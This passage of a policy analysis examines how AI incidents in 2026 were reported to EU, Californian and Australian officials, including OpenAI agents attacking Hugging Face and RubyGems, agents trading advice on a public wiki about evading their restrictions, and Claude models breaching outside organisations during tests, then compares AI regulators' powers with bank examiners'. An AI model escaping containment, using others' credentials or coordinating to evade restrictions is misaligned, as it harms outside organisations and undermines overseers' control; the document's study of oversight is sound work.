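Researchers reported on 11 September that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download software, and had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. The Commission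 therefore seems to have learned of the May incident from the researchers in September.

OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and the wiki as a case of "misalignment", its term for models behaving in unintended ways. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that only the Hugging Face attack went through the company's traditional security response. This choice of label probably affected who outside the company heard about each incident, because a security team has procedures for notifying victims and authorities, while misalignment researchers are used to writing up odd behaviour when they have time.

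### Anthropic's search of its own records

According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure and identified three incidents in which Claude models had entered the live systems of outside organisations. Mistakes in the test setup had left an internet connection open. The incidents dated back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

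Anthropic publicly disclosed the incidents on 30 July, shortly after telling the Commission. If it started the review after 21 July, it found and disclosed them within nine days. But the earliest incident was about three months old by then, and no reporting deadline could have brought it to light sooner because the company apparently hadn't noticed it.

Anthropic's case suggests that requiring developers to search for incidents would add more than shortening the reporting deadline. The EU AI Act comes close to such a requirement, because developers of systemic-risk models must "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them. A developer could argue that it can only keep track of incidents it has noticed. The Commission could reply that a company that keeps complete logs but never reads them isn't keeping track of incidents, though the Commission hasn't yet had to defend that position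 in public.

### An Australian portal and a Google incident

OpenAI accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government received a report of the access on 10 September, twelve weeks later. Whether that was slow depends on when OpenAI noticed it. In a 28 July update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its review was still finding a small number of cases in which models had used other people's exposed credentials, some of them unconnected with Hugging Face. OpenAI reported the Medicare access promptly if such a review uncovered it in early September, but if staff knew in June, the government went more than two months without being told.

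Australian privacy law would have been little help. It requires an organisation to report serious breaches of the personal data it holds. If the access exposed any data, the duty would have fallen on the agency running the portal, not on OpenAI, and an agency can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

In September, after a press report, Google confirmed that it had had an incident in May. This is the only one of these cases the public first learned about from journalists. Google may have told a government in confidence before then, but outsiders would have no way of knowing. Without the press report, the incident might well have stayed out of public view.

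### Did EU law require a report?

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident as an event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition was written for AI systems, so it is awkward to apply to a duty on model developers.

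A break-in that exposes private data might count as serious harm to property or as an infringement of data protection law. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it expressly lists serious cybersecurity breaches. The Hugging Face attack fits that category well.

The exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market is the bigger obstacle. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concludes that this exemption probably puts the attack outside the Act's reporting rules. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. DIGITAL SME stresses that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe and that its developer had duties under the Act.

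MLex (2026) notes that the exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, and asks what this means for a model that escapes from a contained test. Lawyers could argue that the escape turned a laboratory test into a real-world one. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

Herbosch seems to have the stronger argument, because at least one of the models was on sale in Europe. OpenAI could still object that the test version had its safeguards off and that the internal model caused most of the damage. If only the internal model had been involved, the Commission would have had a much weaker case for demanding a report.

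The wiki and RubyGems incidents are harder to fit into the definition because no one has demonstrated concrete harm in either case. The Next Web observes that unintended model behavior with no measurable consequence has no obvious reporting deadline, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report either incident. Euractiv concludes that the company may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly. A narrow reading can be legal and still deprive officials of the information they most need. The AI Office might have learned more about the coming risk from knowing that agents had spent seven weeks coordinating on a public website than from a report filed after the damage.

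Developers lose little by reporting a doubtful case. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But that assurance doesn't bind courts in California, where OpenAI now faces a lawsuit.

### Did SB 53 require a report?

The statute probably did not require a report in any of these cases. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies it to the Hugging Face attack. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. The remaining kind involves a model deceiving its developer, and it has several conditions.

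They question whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to solve the task. They think another condition may be met, because the evaluation measured hacking ability and wasn't designed to provoke deception. The hardest condition to meet is that the event must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack caused limited financial damage and no physical harm, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses the statute describes.

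Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had shared a message board for weeks. That disclosure strengthens the case for deception only slightly, since responders had found the board on 27 June. The wiki arguably comes closer to showing deception, because agents there traded advice on evading their restrictions, but the condition about catastrophic risk would be just as hard to meet. Fortune (2026) reported that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose the wiki.

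Arnold and Llerena also point out that officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether catastrophic risk has risen, without the information a report would contain. A developer that is unsure whether the law applies can therefore file nothing, and nobody will have the evidence to prove it wrong.

California would have learned little even from a mandatory report. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that the public still couldn't answer, including whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents earlier, how long it took to detect the breach, and how well it had secured the test environment. OpenAI's August report covers all of these at length, but the form that SB 53 prescribes doesn't directly require answers to any of them.

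| Incident | EU rules | SB 53 | What officials are known to have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably reportable, because a model on sale took part | Probably not reportable | OpenAI told the Commission by 21 July |
| German wiki | Doubtful, with no clear harm | Probably not reportable | A report to the Commission, undated and disputed |
| RubyGems | Doubtful, for the same reason | Probably not reportable | No formal EU report by 18 September |
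| Anthropic's three breaches | Probably reportable if a model on sale took part | Probably not reportable | Anthropic told the Commission by 30 July |
| Medicare portal | Doubtful, with the effect outside the EU | Probably not reportable without injury | A report to Australia on 10 September |
| Google's May incident | Depends on the harm and the model | Depends on the harm | Unclear |

The companies reported more than California's law required. Both also told officials under EU law about the attacks on outside organisations, when nobody could have fined them for staying silent. OpenAI's record is weaker on events that caused no obvious damage, where the rules are also least clear.

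### How governments responded

European officials began with conversations. On 31 July they told reporters that both companies would send more information and that they would see whether they needed to follow up more formally. The Commission sent general requests in late August and specific questions about the incidents in the autumn. By mid-October it had still not established a breach of the Act, Hardwareluxx reported. Regnier's criticism was sharper. On 7 September he warned that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. Later, according to etailment, a Commission spokesman said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control.

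Britain's data protection regulator said on 3 August that it was closely following events at OpenAI and Anthropic and that it regularly engages with both companies, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says it is monitoring developments after rogue AI agent hacks*. This was a modest response, given the regulator's powers to demand documents and inspect premises.

Formal inquiries in the United States began slowly. In September, Senator Hawley opened an inquiry and California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI. The FTC sent its demands on 14 October, twelve weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. By then both companies had published their own accounts. Investigators could check those accounts against the records, but could not influence which records the companies kept in the first days. California filed its lawsuit in November.

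OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but probably not the wiki incident, in which the agents used a site open to everyone. As quoted, the proposal concerns monitoring, so the company would learn of an incident but the state might not.

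Euractiv reports that on 16 September OpenAI also published an internal framework for reporting misalignment faster, along with further cases of misalignment. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure is limited. He would prefer legislators to expand existing laws so that the public learns of the next incident, whichever company it happens at.

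### Where the facts came from

Companies supplied most of what is publicly known about the incidents. OpenAI's technical report is the main source for what its staff saw in May, June and July, and Anthropic's review is the main source for its three breaches. Soon after the Hugging Face attack, DIGITAL SME complained that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it.

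Unlike the other victims, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, contained it and went to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. It reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and its records helped OpenAI confirm the connection on 20 July. Outside researchers found the wiki and RubyGems incidents without any special access. Journalists prompted Google's confirmation and established that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks.

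None of the dates in these timelines first became public because a government used its legal powers. That could change, since the AI Office, the FTC and the California Attorney General have all demanded documents that the public hasn't seen. The Attorney General's complaint may draw on some of them.

The record is hard to judge from outside because neither the AI Office nor Cal OES publishes incident reports. A company could have reported any of these events to either agency without the public knowing. Outsiders know about OpenAI's reports to the EU only because Commission officials chose to mention them, and press accounts about the wiki contradict each other.

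Six cases also can't show how often such incidents happen. Only Anthropic's review has a published total to compare against, with three incidents in more than 140,000 runs, but it covers one company's evaluations and not the much larger amount of work that agents do inside developers every day. Bonta's figure of 80 known incidents depends on what companies and researchers have counted as an incident. The cases that became public were also easier to find. Anyone could read the messages on the German wiki, but if agents had exchanged the same messages in a company's private database, outside researchers could not have seen them.

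## What bank examiners can see, compared with AI regulators

Most of what officials knew about the incidents of 2026 came from companies, researchers and journalists. Bank supervisors depend much less on such reports, because the law lets them enter a bank and read its records. Three US federal agencies share this work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, including the largest ones. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the companies that own banks and some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most other state-chartered banks.

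### Access to everything, without a reason

Section 481 of Title 12 of the US Code gives examiners their main power over national banks. It lets an examiner make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath, according to the text reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*. The Comptroller, who heads the OCC, can have a bank examined more often than the law requires.

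An examiner reviewing property loans can pick the files herself instead of accepting the ones the bank offers. If a file looks odd, she can ask for the credit committee's minutes that afternoon and then question the manager who approved the loan. She doesn't have to name a rule the bank may have broken, and often she won't know yet whether it broke one.

The closest AI equivalent to a bank examiner's access to documents is a request for information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, but officials must tie the request to a duty in the Act, and the company's lawyers search for the documents. Article 75a is closer to an examination, but it covers only AI systems. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws contain nothing comparable. No AI law lets officials question staff under oath. The FTC can, but only when investigating a possible violation.

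Examiners can also follow a bank's dealings into its affiliates, the companies under common ownership with it. If an affiliate refuses, the bank can face a penalty of up to $5,000 a day, which is a small sum for a large bank. It could also forfeit its rights and franchise as a national bank, which would end its business, so few banks would refuse.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, a foreign bank's subsidiary can get US deposit insurance only if the parent first commits in writing to let the FDIC examine the subsidiary's affiliates. The EU sets no such condition for AI developers. If it required every provider of a systemic-risk model to accept inspections wherever it keeps its engineers and records, officials could inspect a laboratory in California as well as a sales office in Dublin. The US government might still forbid the company to let them in.

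Bank examiners may already be able to look at a small part of what AI developers do. Under the Bank Service Company Act, the OCC examines certain services that other companies provide to banks (OCC, 2026). A developer whose model handles a bank's bookkeeping could be subject to these examinations. Examiners could look only at that service, though, so they would learn very little about unreleased models.

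### Examinations and reports on a timetable

Section 1820(d) of the same title requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. In 2026 Congress raised the asset limit for the longer cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion, effective 14 September, according to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026). As many as 188 more banks may qualify, according to Sanneh's *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (2026). Large banks must still be examined at least every 12 months.

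Bank examiners visit on a schedule, so they look at a bank even when nobody suspects a problem, and the bank has no reason to treat a visit as an accusation. No AI law gives officials anything similar. The AI Office must have grounds for each evaluation and could go years without evaluating a particular developer's model. The annual Illinois audit comes closest, but a private firm that the company chooses will conduct it.

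Federal agencies may accept a state's examination of a bank in place of their own in alternate years if the state's work is good enough. California, New York and Illinois could share work in a similar way if they had examination powers, with each state examining a few companies and sending its findings to the other two. The three states will ask developers for nearly the same safety framework, and none of them has many specialists.

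Between examinations, supervisors rely on standardised reports that every insured bank files four times a year, usually within about a month of the end of the quarter. The several hundred entries are defined the same way for every bank. If one bank's property lending grows by 40 percent while its competitors' grows by 5 percent, an analyst can see this without visiting the bank. Most of the data are public, so journalists can see it too. A bank that knowingly files a false report can be fined for each day the report stays uncorrected. The statutory maximum is $1 million or 1 percent of the bank's assets per day, whichever is less, and the agencies raise the dollar figure for inflation.

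Developers also send summaries to Cal OES quarterly by default, but unlike banks' quarterly filings, these have no standard form. One company may send a page and another fifty, so an analyst can't compare them item by item. The EU's model report is more detailed than a bank's quarterly filing, but each report covers only one model. No developer files quarterly figures on how it uses all its models.

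### Teams that stay at the bank

The OCC and the Federal Reserve assign teams to the largest banks year-round, and these teams divide the required examination into smaller reviews. The teams meet regularly with each bank's risk managers and read many of the internal reports that its executives read, so they can notice when a weekly report stops coming.

The OCC is now reducing its examiners' presence at banks. On 28 September 2026, Comptroller Jonathan Gould announced limits on the number of days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). No government has a permanent team at an AI developer. METR's team at Anthropic has something like a resident examiner's access, but it can't order the company to change anything.

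In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises a little over 110 of the largest banking groups. Each has a joint supervisory team of ECB staff and supervisors from the countries where the bank operates. The team's coordinator usually comes from a country other than the bank's own and moves on after a few years. Separate inspectors carry out the longer on-site missions and report back to the team, so the team that knows the bank best isn't the only one assessing it.

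The ECB can demand any information it needs for supervision, copy books and records, and ask staff for explanations. It can enter premises without warning if the inspection needs it. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check only the same narrow points as under Article 75a of the AI Act. The ECB can also fine a bank up to 10 percent of its annual turnover and impose daily penalties until the bank complies, which the AI Office has no clear power to do.

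The EU has already built much of what the AI Office lacks, but for supervising banks. Joint teams like the ECB's might suit AI well, because the AI Office could borrow specialists from member states that have them. The ECB's access would be hard to copy, because the banks it supervises have their head offices in countries where its inspectors can enter, while most frontier developers are in the United States.

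### Privileged documents and secret findings

Some of the most useful documents in a company are its lawyers' analyses of what went wrong. Attorney-client privilege normally keeps them out of court. But most US courts hold that a company gives up the privilege towards everyone if it shows such a document to a government agency, as K&L Gates explains. People suing the company can then demand the document.

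Under an exception Congress made for banks, section 1828(x), giving information to a banking supervisor "shall not be construed as waiving" any privilege (quoted in vLex's *Dodd Frank Update*). A bank can therefore show the OCC its lawyers' memo on a mis-selling scandal and still withhold it from customers who are suing. It is disputed whether examiners can demand the memo. The agencies had long claimed that they can, but seven law firms argued that they can't in a 2018 memorandum, NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*.

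None of the AI laws appears to contain a similar exception, so OpenAI, which California is suing over the Hugging Face attack, would take a considerable risk if it gave CAISI or the AI Office its lawyers' account of the attack. New York may be different, probably by accident. Section 1828(x) protects what "any person" submits to a state bank supervisor in any supervisory or regulatory process, and New York put its AI office inside the department that supervises the state's banks. On a literal reading, the section would protect privileged documents that a developer gave to New York's office but not those it gave to California's regulators, though a court might decide that Congress meant it to cover only banking.

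Bank supervisors also keep their findings secret. A bank may not publish the rating it gets for its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market movements. This secrecy encourages banks to be frank and prevents a poor rating from starting a run on deposits. But if a bank hasn't carried out the Comptroller of the Currency's recommendations within 120 days, the Comptroller may put pressure on it by publishing the examination report, after giving 90 days' notice.

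The AI regimes are about as secretive towards the public as bank supervision is, but they differ in who checks the officials. The U.S. Code provision that lets banking agencies share confidential findings with one another does not limit access by congressional committees or by the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. In California, legislators have no clear way to see the summaries of internal use, so they can't easily find out whether Cal OES acted on a worrying one.

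### Where the EU's power goes further

The EU has a stronger power to test products than bank examiners do. Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own experiments on a model, including its weights. Section 481 is broad enough to let examiners look at a bank's risk models, but they usually read the bank's own tests instead of running the models themselves. Gould (2026) seems to think that supervisors rely too heavily on banks' own figures. In his July anniversary speech, *One Year Accomplishments*, he promised "more direct validation of our larger banks' balance sheets".

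The closest banking equivalent to an evaluation under Article 92 of the EU AI Act is the Federal Reserve's stress test. Large banks send the Fed detailed data on their loans and trading positions, and the Fed uses its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. This lets the Fed check the banks' claims, though it doesn't go as deep as an Article 92 evaluation.

The stress test, however, is scheduled, and banks must take it even if they have done nothing wrong. The AI Office needs one of the grounds in Article 92 to test a model. Investigating a systemic risk is a broad enough ground that a determined AI Office could probably justify testing every new frontier model, but it would have to make the case each time, and a company could challenge it.

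| Bank supervisor's power | EU | California | New York and Illinois | UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine all records, with no ground needed | Documents on request, if relevant to a duty; search of records only for AI systems | No | No; from 2028 Illinois auditors see what the audit needs | No |
| Question staff under oath | Questions during inspections of AI systems, without an oath | Not under SB 53 | No | No; informal conversations |
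| Full examination every year | No | No | Illinois: private audit from 2028 | No; tests by agreement |
| Standardised quarterly reports | Report on each model from Code signatories | Quarterly summaries with no set form | Summaries from 2027 with no set form | No |
| Permanent team at the largest firms | No | No | No | No |
| Test the product independently | Yes, up to the weights, but with a ground | No | No | Yes, if the developer agrees |
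| Protect privileged documents it receives | No equivalent of the US banking rule | None apparent | New York: arguably, through the banking statute | None apparent |
| Keep findings secret but open to oversight | Secret; public sees little | Reports secret; legislators' access to summaries unclear | Illinois publishes redacted audits | Institutes choose what to publish |

The Illinois row on secrecy is unusual because anyone will be able to read a redacted audit of a frontier developer, whereas a bank's customers never see its examination report.

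### Bank supervision in 2026

People who cite bank supervision as a model often mean the stricter version that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies have since become smaller and their examiners have less freedom to act on what they find, but the statutes that give examiners access have hardly changed.

The OCC had 3,138 employees on 30 September 2025, of whom 66 percent, or about 2,070, were examiners. It had 3,530 employees a year earlier and 3,956 in 2017, according to the OCC's *Key Data & Statistics*. U.S. Treasury budget figures, which count full-time equivalents, appear to show a drop from 3,482 in fiscal 2025 to 2,767 in 2026, with little change planned for 2027. In the previous year's budget, the Treasury had planned a deeper cut, to 2,571.

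The Federal Reserve is shrinking its supervision division in Washington from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, mainly through departures and retirements, according to Finance News Network's *Federal Reserve to Shrink Supervision Division*. Staff at the Fed's 12 regional banks, who are not included in those figures, conduct most of its examinations, according to Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight*. The Fed also plans to cut its whole workforce by about 10 percent over a couple of years.

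These totals cover banks of every size, so they don't show how many people watch the largest ones. A US Senate inquiry into JPMorgan Chase's 2012 trading losses found that the OCC had about 65 examiners at that bank alone. Today's team may be smaller, but 65 is nearly twice the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit, which covers every developer.

The rules changed as well. Since 2 November 2026, a joint rule of the OCC and the FDIC has limited what examiners can demand that a bank fix. Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine “Unsafe Or Unsound Practices”* (2026) describes three levels:

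- For formal enforcement, such as an order to stop a practice, the practice must have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so, or threaten the deposit insurance fund with a material loss.
- For a "matter requiring attention", which obliges the bank to correct a problem and inform its board, examiners must reasonably expect such harm or find an actual violation of banking law.
- A lesser weakness gets only an "observation", and the bank doesn't have to act on it.

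Weak policies, processes or documents no longer justify the first two levels unless they threaten the bank's finances or break a law, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Finalize Standards For Unsafe Or Unsound Practices And MRAs* (2026). The Fed didn't join the rule but has adopted similar standards in guidance.

Large banks also have fewer documents to prepare for examiners. In March the OCC dropped its guidelines requiring banks with at least $100 billion in assets to write and test recovery plans, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks* (2026). It has also proposed applying its stricter governance standards only to banks with more than $700 billion in assets, which would reduce the number of banks covered from 31 to five, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*. In July, Gould still described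 this as a proposal.

On 6 October, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, announced that it is reorganising supervision into five regions, each with a leader responsible for all supervision there. Examiners will stay where they are and keep their current banks, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026).

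The agencies argue that narrower supervision works better. Bowman has said that examiners spent too much time on procedural shortcomings and too little on the risks that cause banks to fail. Critics, including former Fed officials, worry that a smaller and more timid staff will miss the next crisis. The rule is too new for anyone to know who is right. On 18 November, Gould said the OCC would "double down" on its reforms over the next two years, according to Newsroom America's *OCC's Gould Vows to 'Double Down' on Deregulation* (2026).

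### The case for bank-style access to AI developers

The main argument for giving AI officials similar access is that developers hold nearly all the evidence, and what happened inside them came out late. For example, when OpenAI found on 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal service, an examiner with access to the security records could have asked why the company was about to resume its hacking evaluations.

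A yearly examination would probably have missed the warning period. The attack on Hugging Face began about 46 days after OpenAI staff saw the first known warning, and a two-week visit at a random time of year would have overlapped with that period about one time in six. A permanent team would have had a much better chance of catching the problem, but it would have had to recognize the importance of a message board that OpenAI's own leaders had overlooked.

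Examiners could help more with incidents that were discovered later. Anthropic searched its records and found its three breaches only after a rival's accident made the news. An examiner could have told every developer to run the same search and then checked a sample. Companies also have a reason to review their own logs if they expect an outsider to read them.

### What opponents say, and what can be answered

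Banks accept examination in return for a charter, deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank. But inspection doesn't always depend on such a bargain. Federal inspectors regularly enter mines and meat plants, whose owners get no public insurance, because an accident would harm other people. The same is true of frontier AI, although opponents argue that officials have no claim to bank-style access because AI developers get none of the benefits that banks do. Bank supervisors do have a threat that AI officials lack, because a bank that lost its deposit insurance would quickly lose its customers.

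Another objection is that AI examiners wouldn't know what to measure. A bank's capital ratio is the money it has available to absorb losses divided by its assets, weighted for risk. A bank with $8 billion of capital and $100 billion of weighted assets has a ratio of 8 percent, which any examiner can compare with another bank's 10 percent. Nobody has a comparable number for how safely a developer runs its models, although UK AISI's pass rates do measure what a model can do.

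Congress created the OCC in 1863 and examiners were soon visiting national banks, but US agencies set their first general numerical minimums for capital ratios only in 1981. Until then, examiners relied on judgment and on comparisons between banks. AI officials could start with things that a company can count: how many models its staff use internally, how many agents can act without a person's approval, how long each model ran before its first safety test, and how often agents broke their limits. Some of these numbers would turn out to be useless, and officials would have to collect them for a while to find out which.

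The measurement problem is a bigger obstacle when examiners try to act on what they find. An AI examiner today would mostly be limited to finding weak procedures, because nobody can yet calculate the harm they might cause. Under a standard like the new banking rule, she could see everything but couldn't require changes unless the company had broken a law. That would give developers another reason to keep their safety frameworks vague.

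Protecting trade secrets is a serious concern, as the bank agencies' own record shows. Gould told senators in February that a breach of the OCC's email had taken nearly two years to identify and stop (Gould, 2026, *Statement of Jonathan V. Gould*). An office that held several developers' training methods would be a very attractive target.

Officials can reduce the danger by reviewing sensitive material without copying it. In July 2026 the bank regulators said they would limit how they send and store highly sensitive information, review more of it at the bank, and tell a bank within 72 hours if its data had been compromised (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). AI examiners could follow the same rules from the start and test weights only on the developer's own computers. They would then depend on the company to show them the right machine, so they would need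 a way to check that the model on it was the one the company's staff use.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment also limits what examiners could do, because it protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining, and in 2015 it counted only four such trades. Developers would argue that AI development isn't a fifth, and they might well win, but that wouldn't rule out routine inspections. In 1978 the Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the employer refuses to let them in, but that they can get one without evidence against that employer by showing a judge that the visit follows a neutral plan. Congress could write the same procedure into an AI law.

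The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for the social media platform X in its challenge to a California law that made platforms report how they moderate certain kinds of content. Developers could cite that ruling to challenge a requirement to publish their views on catastrophic risk. The ruling would help them much less against an examiner, who reads existing records and publishes nothing. Confidential examination may therefore be less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than some of the disclosure rules now in force, though no court has considered the question for AI. Individual engineers could still refuse to answer under oath if the answer might incriminate them.

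AI regulators would have more trouble finding qualified staff than paying them. Banks fund the OCC through fees, so it doesn't depend on Congress for its budget, and New York will also charge registered developers for its office. A fee of 0.1 percent of revenue would raise $20 million a year from a developer with $20 billion in revenue. At $250,000 per person, including overheads, that would pay for 80 staff, more than twice as many as the AI Office's evaluation unit has.

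The last objection is that examiners who spend years with one company start to see things its way. The GAO raised this concern about the FDIC again in a June 2026 letter (also covered in Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*). Some of the FDIC's case managers, who help decide whether to escalate a bank's problems, are not rotated between banks. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog agency suggests changes to FDIC supervision, HUD disaster recovery* (2026) reports the GAO's view that this "could compromise their independence". The FDIC had carried out one of the GAO's four recommendations from 2024, but not the one on rotation.

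Bank regulators can rotate examiners, send separate inspectors as the ECB does, or, as in the US, bar senior examiners from working for the bank they examined for a year after they leave government. These are good safeguards where there are enough people. AI has a much smaller pool of experts, who already move between developers, institutes and regulators, and a strict one-year ban might deter many of them from government work.

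Rotating examiners doesn't help if the pressure comes from above. Mint reports that, according to several people, supervisors sidelined some Fed examiners or took them off the job after banks complained to Bowman. An AI office could face the same problem. Independent examiners may also act too slowly. The review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse that Bowman commissioned found that Fed examiners had been slow to act, according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. Auditors such as the GAO can discover such failures because they can read what the examiners wrote at the time. An AI examination law would need to give someone outside the agency the same right.
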